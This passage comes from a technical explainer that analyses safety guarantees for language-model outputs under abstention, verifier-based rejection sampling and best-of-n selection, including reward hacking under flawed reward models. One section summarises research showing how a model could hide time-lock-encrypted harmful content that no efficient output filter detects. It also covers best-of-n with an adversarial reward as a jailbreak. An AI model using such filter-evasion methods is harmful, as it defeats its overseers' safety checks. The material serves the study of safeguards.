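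The gap can also be small. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, a similar study from 2026, found that 17% to 60% of answers still had text at the same target. Of those, 89% to 96% were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset.

Any single score has to give a refusal some value, so none avoids the problem. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that refusals count as correct answers in a hallucination rate over all questions, but as wrong answers in overall accuracy. A system can therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing at random. Comparing error rates at the same share of questions answered removes this advantage.

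A developer can instead promise a limit on the error rate among the answers given, as with *Learn then Test*. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this for question answering, using an upper confidence limit on that error rate. If this rule were applied to long biographies, with one false claim counting as an error, refusals would not make up for mistakes in the biographies that users receive. If the model seldom writes a wholly correct biography and the score cannot identify the correct ones, the system will have to refuse every request.

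## What does rejecting outputs until a verifier accepts guarantee?

Rejection sampling draws answers from the base model until a verifier accepts one, whereas refusing after every rejection would leave many users with no answer. Every answer users see has passed the verifier, but some may still be unsafe, and on some prompts most may be.

### The distribution that rejection produces

Let A be the probability that the verifier accepts a fresh draw, and let y be an answer that it accepts. The system returns y on the first draw with probability p(y). It returns y on the second draw with probability (1 − A)·p(y), because the first draw must have failed, and so on. The total is:

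q(y) = p(y) × (1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …) = p(y)/A

Answers that the verifier rejects have probability zero, and each accepted answer has its base probability multiplied by 1/A, where A is the probability that the verifier accepts a single draw. The expected number of draws, N, is also 1/A, because the system always makes one draw and starts again with probability 1 − A, which gives N = 1 + (1 − A)N.

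The factor is the same for every accepted answer, so filtering does not change their relative probabilities. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa. If the verifier accepts both sentences, the ratio is still 100 after filtering. The paper also proves that the filtered distribution is the closest to the base model among all distributions that never produce a rejected answer. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities.

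### How many accepted answers are unsafe?

For a given prompt, let p be the base model's unsafe rate, f the verifier's miss rate and t its pass rate. Each draw has probability pf of being an unsafe answer that the verifier accepts, and probability (1 − p)t of being a safe one that it accepts. The unsafe share of the answers shown is therefore:

pf / (pf + (1 − p)t)

In the running example, the share is 0.0005/0.941, or 0.053%, the same 1 in 1,882 as when the system refuses after one rejection.

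Now suppose a user finds a prompt on which 90% of the base model's answers are unsafe. With the same filter, the unsafe share of accepted answers is 0.045/0.14, or 32%. The filter still divides the odds of an unsafe answer by t/f, which is 19, but those odds start at 9 to 1 on this prompt, compared with 1 to 99 on an ordinary request, so they fall only to about 1 to 2. To bring the unsafe share down to 0.1% while passing the same fraction of safe answers, the filter could miss only about 1 unsafe answer in 9,500.

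If a jailbreak makes every answer unsafe, the system keeps drawing until the filter wrongly accepts one. This takes 20 draws on average, and the user always gets an unsafe answer. Only a verifier that never accepts an unsafe output, such as a proof checker with the right specification, guarantees that every returned answer is safe. Its wrong rejections only increase the number of draws.

### One attempt or many?

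A system can limit the number of draws and refuse if none of them passes. On the prompt with a 90% unsafe rate, the outcomes are:

| Draws allowed | Unsafe answer shown | Safe answer shown | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 17.7% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 52.8% | 22.1% |
| Unlimited | 32.1% | 67.9% | 0% |

In every row, 32% of the answers shown are unsafe. Retries on this prompt replace refusals with answers that are unsafe at the same rate. On ordinary requests, the filter accepts 94% of first draws, so unlimited retries raise the risk of showing an unsafe answer only from 0.050% to 0.053% per request.

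With at most T draws, the risk is at most T times the risk of a single draw. The system can show an unsafe answer only if a draw is unsafe and the verifier accepts it, and each draw adds at most pf to that probability. By the same argument, any individual answer is at most T times as likely as under the base model. This is a ratio bound with k = T, so it covers every kind of harm on every prompt. Without a limit on draws, k is 1/A, which can be arbitrarily large on prompts where the verifier rejects almost everything.

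Refusing at random also limits the effect of retries. The posterior sampling method of Emmenegger and colleagues can refuse with 10% probability at each draw, which would reduce the risk from 32% to 18% on the prompt in the table.

A limit on draws gives little protection against a user who can resubmit the prompt. Someone who sends it 20 times to a system that allows one draw each time has a 60% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The system has to count repeated and reworded requests from the same person toward the limit, which is much harder than counting draws within a single request.

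The average unsafe rate is also a poor guide to the effect of retries. Suppose that 1% of requests have an unsafe rate of 90% and the rest have a rate of about 0.1%, so the average is again 1%. With one attempt, the risk is 0.05% per request, the same as if every request had a 1% unsafe rate. With unlimited retries, the risk is 0.33%, about six times what the formula gives for the average rate. Almost all of that risk comes from the few difficult requests, which a careful system would have refused.

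These calculations assume that the filter has the same 5% miss rate on every prompt. Suppose instead that it misses all the unsafe answers on one prompt in 20 and none on the others. If 90% of the answers to each prompt are unsafe, the risk with unlimited retries is about 90% on that one prompt and zero on the other 19, or 4.5% on average. Retries therefore add the most risk when the filter's mistakes vary from draw to draw, because each retry is then another chance to draw an answer that the filter misjudges.

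### False acceptances in coding tests

Programming looks like a good use for retries because unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, can accept or reject it automatically. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often incorrect programs pass these tests. They used the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, as the verifier, then checked whether accepted programs were correct with much larger sets of hidden tests. They drew at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

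Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often incorrect. In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

Even with unlimited retries, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of accepted programs that are correct. If a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than that, the weaker model cannot match it by retrying. Several models in the study had ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. These models are now old, but the same ceiling applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

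Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Each draw is independent of the last, but the verifier usually accepts a program for an easy problem early, so later attempts are mostly on hard problems. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the verifier has the running example's error rates. Of the programs it accepts on the first attempt, 5% are wrong. The share is 16% on the second attempt and 28% on the third.

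If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only when fewer than 20% of accepted programs are wrong. In this example, the system should stop after two attempts. At the same ratio of harm to benefit, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when sampling was free. If errors are harmful enough, a weak model should not attempt the problems at all. For some models, however, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

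When there are many problems to solve, the system can spend its next attempt on a different one. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares retrying each problem until the verifier accepts with giving every unsolved problem one attempt per round. It proves that working in rounds yields more correct, accepted answers per attempt when problems vary in difficulty and the verifier's two error rates add up to less than 1, which means the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

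In the example above, a first attempt at a problem has a 47.5% chance of producing a correct answer that the verifier accepts, while a second attempt at a problem where the first attempt failed has a 20% chance. Meir and colleagues found that a small Llama model solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems after one round, but only 34% when it used the same number of attempts to retry each problem until it was solved.

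Their measure counts correct answers but doesn't penalize wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Still, working in rounds makes it easy to limit the risk, because stopping after three rounds gives every problem at most three attempts.

### Rejecting one piece at a time

Rejecting a whole answer because of one bad sentence wastes the rest of the text. Checking each piece as the model writes it and redrawing only the pieces that fail takes less compute, but it produces a different distribution of answers than rejecting whole answers does.

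Suppose an answer has two equally likely openings, both of which pass the verifier. 90% of continuations pass after the first opening and 10% pass after the second. With whole-answer rejection, 45% of draws pass with the first opening and 5% pass with the second, so the first opening appears in 90% of the final answers. With stepwise rejection, the system keeps whichever opening it drew and redraws the continuation until one passes, so each opening appears in half of the final answers.

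Kim and colleagues describe the same effect when a system bans the word "malaria" by removing it from the model's choices at each step. Rejecting whole answers that contain the word would make sentence openings about mosquitoes spreading disease less common, since many of them lead to "malaria". The stepwise ban leaves these openings as common as before and forces a different ending.

The difference affects safety because openings that lead to more rejections also tend to lead to more harmful answers that the filter misses. In the running example, pass rates of 90% and 10% imply that about 6% of continuations are unsafe after the first opening and 94% after the second. With the same model and filter, 5% of the answers shown are unsafe under whole-answer rejection, compared with 24% under stepwise rejection.

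Kang and colleagues' C-SafeGen uses stepwise rejection. It treats a long enough stretch of text, up to a likely full stop or line break, as a claim, and a guardrail model then scores the answer so far. If the score is too low, the system deletes only the latest claim and draws another. If it gets stuck, it randomly changes the model's stored internal state to produce different continuations.

Kang and colleagues state a theorem that this procedure, without the random changes, produces exactly the restricted distribution. The theorem assumes that if the guardrail rejects the beginning of an answer, it also rejects the whole answer. The example with two openings meets this assumption because the guardrail accepts both openings. According to the theorem, the first opening should appear in 90% of answers, but it appears in 50%, so the theorem is false as stated.

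The mistake is in a sum in the proof. Let u be the probability that the guardrail rejects the next claim, and v the probability of drawing one particular claim that it accepts. The probability that the system eventually keeps this claim is:

v + uv + u²v + … = v/(1 − u)

The proof multiplies each term by an extra 1 − u, so the total is v. After the second opening, u is 0.9, so each acceptable continuation becomes ten times as likely, compared with twice as likely under whole-answer rejection.

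The theorem would hold if the system restarted from the beginning after every rejection, because the procedure would then be ordinary rejection sampling that detects failures early. The system would no longer save computation by keeping accepted claims, but it could not get stuck after an opening that has no acceptable continuation.

### Correcting the stepwise distribution

Stepwise rejection can also produce the right distribution if the system accepts each opening with a probability equal to its chance of leading to an acceptable answer. In the example, it would accept the first opening 90% of the time and the second 10%, which restores the 90/10 split.

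*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more general version in which answers have numerical rewards. At each step, the method weights a partial output by the expected value of e^r over its possible completions, where r is the final reward. A yes-or-no filter is a limiting case, with a reward of zero for accepted answers and minus infinity for rejected ones.

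In practice, a system has to estimate these expected values. Madhow and colleagues bound the resulting error in the output distribution by the estimation error multiplied by e^(2B)/2, where B is the reward's maximum absolute value. For B = 5, this factor is about 11,000. A reward that acts like a strict filter must have a large B, so the bound is weakest for the kind of reward a safety filter would use.

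Calculating the exact values can be infeasible. Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and some easily checked rules, no efficient model that writes token by token can reproduce the restricted distribution. Their proof assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. They consider a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a verifier that accepts only correct solutions, so every puzzle in the restricted distribution has a solution. A token-by-token model would therefore have to determine whether a puzzle is solvable before it finished writing the puzzle, which is hard.

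Their own method, GUARD, combines training with whole-answer rejection. They train a copy of the base model to imitate the restricted distribution, draw answers from the copy, and reject those that break the rule. Let g be the restricted distribution of the base model, a′ the trained copy, and g′ the copy's distribution after rejection. Then:

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − ln(acceptance rate of a′)

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so training that makes the left side small limits both the distortion that remains after rejection and the number of draws.

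In one experiment, the language model Gemma 2B wrote 30-token passages that had to contain the word "amazing". The base model included it once in 435 draws, and the trained copy included it in 42%. Prompting the model to use the word also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the passages less varied and moved the word towards the beginning. In another experiment, a version of GPT-2 had to write a very happy last sentence for stories with unhappy openings, and training raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 31%.

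Every answer from GUARD satisfies the rule, but the rule may not capture what the developer wanted, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Training also removes the ratio bound between the base model and the final system, because the trained copy can make a particular answer far more likely than it was under the base model. The KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when this happens. In the "amazing" experiment, KL(g‖g′) was 0.633. By itself, this value is consistent with up to 47% of the system's answers being ones that the restricted base model practically never gives. Kim and colleagues found no sign of such a shift when they compared the two sets of passages, but they tested word choice and sentiment, not safety, and a sample is unlikely to reveal a rare harm.

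### Certifying risk with the filter's own scores

C-SafeGen's calibrated upper limit on risk does not depend on the incorrect theorem about its output distribution. The proof shows that the average risk is below the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. Kang and colleagues instead state that each response's risk is below the limit with that probability, which does not follow. Suppose 10% of responses have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of zero. With enough calibration data, the limit might be 12%. The average risk, 10%, is below this limit, but only 90% of responses have a risk below it. If δ is 5%, the statement about individual responses would require at least 95%.

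The guardrail whose scores define this risk also decides which claims the system keeps, so the measured risk can understate the real one. On the prompt where 90% of raw answers are unsafe, redrawing until the running example's yes-or-no filter accepts leaves 32% of answers unsafe. If that filter also measured the risk, the figure would be 0%, because it has accepted every remaining answer. C-SafeGen's guardrail gives graded scores, so its measured risk is not automatically zero, but redrawing can still lower it without making the answers safer.

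This also limits what the experiments can show, because Kang and colleagues compared methods by their guardrail scores. That favours C-SafeGen, which redraws claims until they pass the guardrail. They tested Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests with added text designed to defeat safety training. C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk of the six methods, and every setting certified for a 10% limit stayed below it. It took about 7 seconds per request, or less than 5 with a cache of earlier guardrail computations, while choosing the safest of ten complete answers took more than 40.

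Measuring the risk with human labels would remove the circularity. The guardrail could still select the answers, and the same inequalities would bound the average harm as judged by human reviewers.

### Harms that no efficient filter can find

A better filter may not solve these problems. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter works. Their main results assume the existence of secure time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that are quick to create but slow to open.

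In a standard version, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. To open the message, the recipient must square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product each time. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way. A quantum computer could break this version, although newer versions may resist such attacks.

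The first result is that an attacker can write harmful prompts that a filter cannot reliably tell from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the target model. A language model normally uses random bits to choose its tokens. The attacker generates an ordinary-looking prompt with such a model, but replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and an encrypted harmful request. Because the encrypted bits look random, the prompt looks like any other that the model might write. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter cannot detect the request this way because it doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle.

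Even a filter with far more computing time fails if the attacker and the target model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message only the model can read. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker.

The result for output filters applies more directly to rejection sampling. For any model with sufficiently varied outputs, Ball and colleagues construct a second model that runs in similar time and hides harmful content in its answers in the same way. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if it runs for longer than the models. Such a filter accepts harmful answers almost as often as harmless ones. Its miss rate is therefore almost equal to its pass rate, and the formula for the unsafe share gives approximately p, so rejecting and redrawing barely changes that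 share.

For this proof, Ball and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it contains the hidden message. They compare this to consequences that become clear only when someone acts on the answer. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but point out that attacks in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone used them. The theorems show that no filter can work for every possible model, but not that filters fail on the models people use today.

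The results also leave several defences open. An output filter is easy to build if it is easy to judge whether an answer is harmful. The theorems do not cover methods that inspect a model's weights or internal activations, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety will require access to these. A filter could also rewrite prompts to destroy hidden messages. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail, but their proof covers only edits that a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the text, could survive.

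Limiting the number of draws still works against harms that no filter can detect, because the resulting ratio bound does not depend on the filter.

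## What does best-of-n selection guarantee, and when do more samples harm?

Best-of-n selection draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one a reward model scores highest, so it needs only a ranking of the answers, not a pass-or-fail judgment of each one. The reward model is usually a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

### At most n times likelier

The system can return an answer y only if at least one of the n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability p(y), so the probability of returning y, written q(y), satisfies:

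q(y) ≤ n × p(y)

This is a ratio bound with k = n, like the one for a limited number of retries. The proof assumes nothing about the reward model, so the bound holds even if an attacker designed that model.

As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), q(y) also has an exact formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers have the same score, the system returns y when all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score strictly lower:

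q(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Suppose an answer has a base probability of 0.1%. If the reward model ranks it above all others, best-of-16 returns it 1.59% of the time, almost 16 times as often. If it ranks in the middle, best-of-16 returns it about once in 2 million requests.

Let ε be the probability that the base model's answer falls in a given set of unsafe answers. If the reward model scores every unsafe answer above every safe one, the system returns an unsafe answer whenever it draws one, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. If the reward model scores every safe answer above every unsafe one, the system returns an unsafe answer only when all n draws are unsafe, which has probability ε^n. In the running example, with ε = 1% and n = 16, the unsafe rate is 14.9% in the worst case and 10⁻³² in the best case. If the scores are unrelated to safety, the rate stays at 1%.

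Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective jailbreak, because an attacker can draw many answers and keep the most harmful one. Even with a reward that always prefers safe answers, plain best-of-n can return an unsafe one, because it must choose from the answers it draws. If 90% of the base model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, all 16 draws will be unsafe 18.5% of the time.

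Some systems apply best-of-n selection to one block of text at a time, drawing n versions of the next block and keeping the best before continuing. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally needs about a tenth as many draws for a similar trade-off between reward and distance from the base model. However, the ratio bound multiplies across blocks, because each block can become up to n times as likely given the text before it. With ten blocks and n = 4, a complete answer could become up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely.

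### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Researchers usually measure how far selection moves the output distribution by the KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

A small KL divergence from the base model suggests that the system has kept most of the base model's abilities. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is 1.84 nats for n = 16.

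The formula comes from replacing each answer with its percentile in the reward model's ranking. If every answer is very improbable, the percentile u of a single draw is close to uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is then the average of ln n + (n − 1)·ln u under this density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

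Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although several earlier papers had treated it as exact. The bound is exact for a continuous ranking and nearly exact when no single answer is likely to appear twice among the n draws. If no answer has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. But for a model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

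Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound could help risk teams keep a deployed model close to a safe reference model. As with GUARD, however, a small divergence does not rule out a large rise in a rare harm. If we know only that the divergence is 1.84 nats, a harm with a base rate of 1% could have risen to 55%, and one with a base rate of one in a million to about 16.5%. The ratio bound for n = 16 limits these rates to 16% and 16 in a million.

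The two measures can rank the safety of methods differently. A best-of-16 answer scores higher on the reward model than a fresh base-model answer at most 16/17 (94%) of the time, because each of the 17 independent draws is equally likely to be the best. Redrawing until an answer scores in the top 2/17 of the base model's distribution achieves the same win rate. Redrawing has a higher divergence, 2.14 nats, but it makes no answer more than 8.5 times as likely as under the base model and needs only 8.5 draws on average. This comparison requires a separate threshold for each prompt, since almost no answers might pass a fixed threshold on some prompts.

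### Filtering before or after ranking

A developer can apply a filter before or after best-of-n selection. Suppose the model draws 16 answers. Filtering first means discarding the answers that the filter rejects and returning the highest-scoring one left. Ranking first means choosing the highest-scoring of the 16 and abstaining if the filter rejects it.

In the running example, each draw has a 0.0005 probability of being unsafe and still passing the filter. A system that filters first can show an unsafe answer only if this happens in at least one of its 16 draws, so its unsafe rate is at most 1 − 0.9995^16, or 0.80%, even if the reward model scores unsafe answers higher than safe ones. The system abstains only if the filter rejects all 16 draws, which happens with probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

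If the system ranks answers before filtering them and the reward model always scores unsafe answers above safe ones, the system chooses an unsafe answer on 14.9% of requests. The filter accepts 5% of these, so users see an unsafe answer on 0.74% of requests. The system abstains on 18.4% of requests, because the filter rejects 95% of the unsafe choices and 5% of the safe ones.

The difference is much larger on a prompt where 90% of the base model's answers are unsafe. This table assumes that the reward model always prefers unsafe answers:

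| Base unsafe rate | Order | Unsafe answer shown | Safe answer shown | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Filter, then rank | 0.80% | 99.2% | About 0% |
| 1% | Rank, then filter | 0.74% | 80.9% | 18.4% |
| 90% | Filter, then rank | 52.1% | 38.9% | 9.0% |
| 90% | Rank, then filter | 5.0% | About 0% | 95.0% |

Ranking first gives the filter only one chance to make a mistake, while filtering first gives it 16, and the reward model then selects any unsafe answer that got through. The advantage of ranking first depends on the two models making unrelated mistakes. If the reward model gives its highest scores to exactly the unsafe answers that the filter misses, ranking first also has an unsafe rate of 0.80% on ordinary prompts and 52.1% on the difficult prompt.

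A system that filters first can also use the number of rejections as a warning. On average, the filter rejects about 1 of 16 draws for an ordinary request and 14 of 16 for the difficult prompt. If the system answered only when at least half the draws passed, it would answer the difficult prompt about once in 1,500 attempts and almost never refuse an ordinary request.

### How more samples can make answers worse

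Reward hacking occurs when optimising a reward model's score lowers true quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that choosing the top-scoring answer can worsen this if the reward model is flawed.

Suppose 20% of the base model's answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and the reward model scores them 0.9. Another 0.1% are wrong but contain some feature that earns a score of 1, and the remaining 79.9% are wrong and score 0. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if it draws at least one correct answer and none of the flawed high scorers, which has probability 0.999^n − 0.799^n:

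| n | Correct answers returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 58.8% |
| 16 | 95.7% |
| 24 | 97.2% |
| 256 | 77.4% |
| 1,024 | 35.9% |
| 4,096 | 1.7% |

The average score rises with n, but accuracy peaks at n = 24 and then falls sharply. The reward model is badly wrong on only one answer in a thousand, but a large enough sample will almost always include such an answer.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much quality such errors can cost. They measure the cost by regret, which is the expected true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the system. A policy here is a distribution over answers to the prompt. Regret depends on two other quantities:

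- The reward model's mean squared error, σ², is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward, over answers drawn from the base model. In the example, if a correct answer has a true reward of 1 and a wrong one has 0, σ² is 0.003.
- Coverage, C, measures how well the base model already represents the comparison policy. It is the average, over answers from the comparison policy, of how many times likelier they are than under the base model. If the comparison policy is the base model restricted to its correct answers, these answers become five times as likely, so C = 5. A higher C means worse coverage.

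No selection method can avoid regret in every case. For any method and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the regret is at least √(Cσ²)/4. With C = 20 and σ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation cannot remove this regret, because the scores do not contain enough information about which answers are good.

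For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times:

C × ln(1/σ)/n + σ√n

The first term falls as n grows because the system is more likely to draw a good answer. The second term rises because, by the ratio bound, selection can make the answers with the largest reward model errors up to n times as likely. The reward model's errors have a mean square of σ² under the base model, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their average size on the selected answers can reach σ√n.

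The best choice of n balances the two terms, but the regret can still be proportional to σ^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, while the lower bound for all methods is proportional to σ. Ignoring constants and coverage, a reward model with an error of σ = 0.001 might allow a regret of 0.001, but best-of-n could only guarantee 0.01. The best n also depends on the prompt, and developers usually don't know it.

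### Limiting the search without limiting the samples

In best-of-n, a single number controls both how widely the system searches and how much it trusts the highest scores. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two. The number of draws N controls the search, and a second parameter, β, controls caution. With scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

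1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the average of max(score − λ, 0)/β over these answers is 1.
3. Give each answer the weight w = max(score − λ, 0)/β. The largest possible weight is M = (1 − λ)/β.
4. Draw up to N new answers in turn, accepting each with probability w/M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If the system accepts none of them, draw one more answer and return it.

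In the mathematics example, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of about 0.40 when N is large. Correct answers have a weight of 4.97, flawed high scorers have 5.97, and other wrong answers have zero. Since correct answers are 200 times as common as flawed high scorers, the system returns a correct answer 99.4% of the time. Increasing N further makes the cutoff estimate more precise but doesn't make the system search for ever higher scores.

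The choice of β still matters. With β = 1, the method is too cautious and returns a correct answer only 34% of the time. With β = 0.0001, only the flawed answers have positive weight, and the method returns one almost every time if N is large enough.

Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times √(Cσ²) + βC + σ²/β if N is large enough for the chosen β. Setting β to √(σ²/C) makes all three terms equal to √(Cσ²), so the method matches the lower bound up to a constant. Choosing this β requires estimates of C and σ, which developers rarely have, so they must tune β instead. The method's last step returns an answer without any selection, so a safety system should abstain at that point.

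### Results on grade-school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the base model. The reward models range from 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Mistral 7B, best-of-n | Mistral 7B, InferenceTimePessimism | Phi-3 Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3 Mini, InferenceTimePessimism |
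|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than no selection, while InferenceTimePessimism gave a small improvement. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n did better, by more than ten percentage points on Mistral 7B. The setup of the comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β but did not tune n. They found that the two methods perform similarly when n is well chosen.

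Their theory offers an explanation. When answers are either right or wrong, restricting the base model to its correct answers makes each more likely by the same factor. In this case, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as proofs.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected true reward may mean little in practice, since developers train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons. They instead analyse the win rate, or how often the selected answer beats another answer. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by this measure. Best-of-n can still suffer from reward hacking, so they propose a variant that provably avoids it and keeps the optimal statistical performance. For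 safety, the win rate has the drawback of counting a catastrophic answer the same as a slightly worse one.

### Finding the peak

A developer who has some true quality labels can estimate where the decline begins. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold. Their method, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both reward model scores and true rewards, and converts each score to a percentile u. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward of best-of-n is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. Setting its derivative to zero gives an equation for the best n:

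∫ r(u) × (1 + n·ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

In the mathematics example, r(u) is 1 between the 79.9th and 99.9th percentiles and zero elsewhere, and the solution is n ≈ 24.

The expected true reward can have more than one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 80th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 27% of the time for n = 6, 0.8% for n = 60 and 63% for n = 10,000, so there are two turning points. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if r(u) has at most one turning point. Otherwise, a solution of the equation could be a minimum, so a developer should plot the whole curve.

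The labelled set must also be large enough to include the errors that cause the decline. In the mathematics example, a set of 1,000 labelled answers has a 37% chance of containing no flawed answers with high scores. If it contains none, the estimated accuracy would keep rising with n.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward model's ranking misleading for only the top 5%. From about n = 50, a tuned method that chooses less greedily gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. In some runs with a quarter of the comparisons deliberately mislabeled, the true reward rose and then fell, and they found the peak by tuning. Where the small model's scores always conflicted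 with the true reward, the best choice was not to select.

### Softer ways to choose

Soft best-of-n, the less greedy method in these experiments, draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(c × score). With c = 0, it is the same as sampling from the base model, and as c grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a limit on its KL divergence. The same algebra gives a ratio bound, which is more useful for safety. With scores between 0 and 1, an answer has the best chance of selection when it scores 1 and all the others score 0, so no answer can become more than k times as likely, where:

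k = n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−c))

With c = 2, k is 5.3 for n = 16 and never exceeds e², or 7.4, however many answers the system draws. In the running example, this limits the unsafe rate to 7.4%, whereas the worst case for ordinary best-of-n approaches 100% as n grows. Similarly, in InferenceTimePessimism's target distribution, no answer becomes more than 1 + 1/β times as likely, or 11 times for β = 0.1.

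Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on Attaq, a dataset designed to expose safety vulnerabilities, using a language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, large n made the answers worse, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage. When the reward model is accurate, their theory favours ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws N + 1 answers, where N is sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. Its output distribution closely approximates the one with the highest expected score for a given KL divergence. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same expected score. No answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely, where μ + 1 is the average number of draws.

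Another remedy is to combine several reward models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a weighted ensemble and reports that calibrating the weights reduced reward hacking on visual question answering and mathematics. Correlation between the models matters because an ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members share.

### Adapting to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that how strongly a system should favour high-scoring answers depends on how the scores for a prompt are distributed. If high scores are rare, the system should favour them strongly, because a cautious rule would seldom select the few excellent answers. If many answers score near the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, they recommend more caution, because small differences between top scores are more likely to reflect the reward model's errors.

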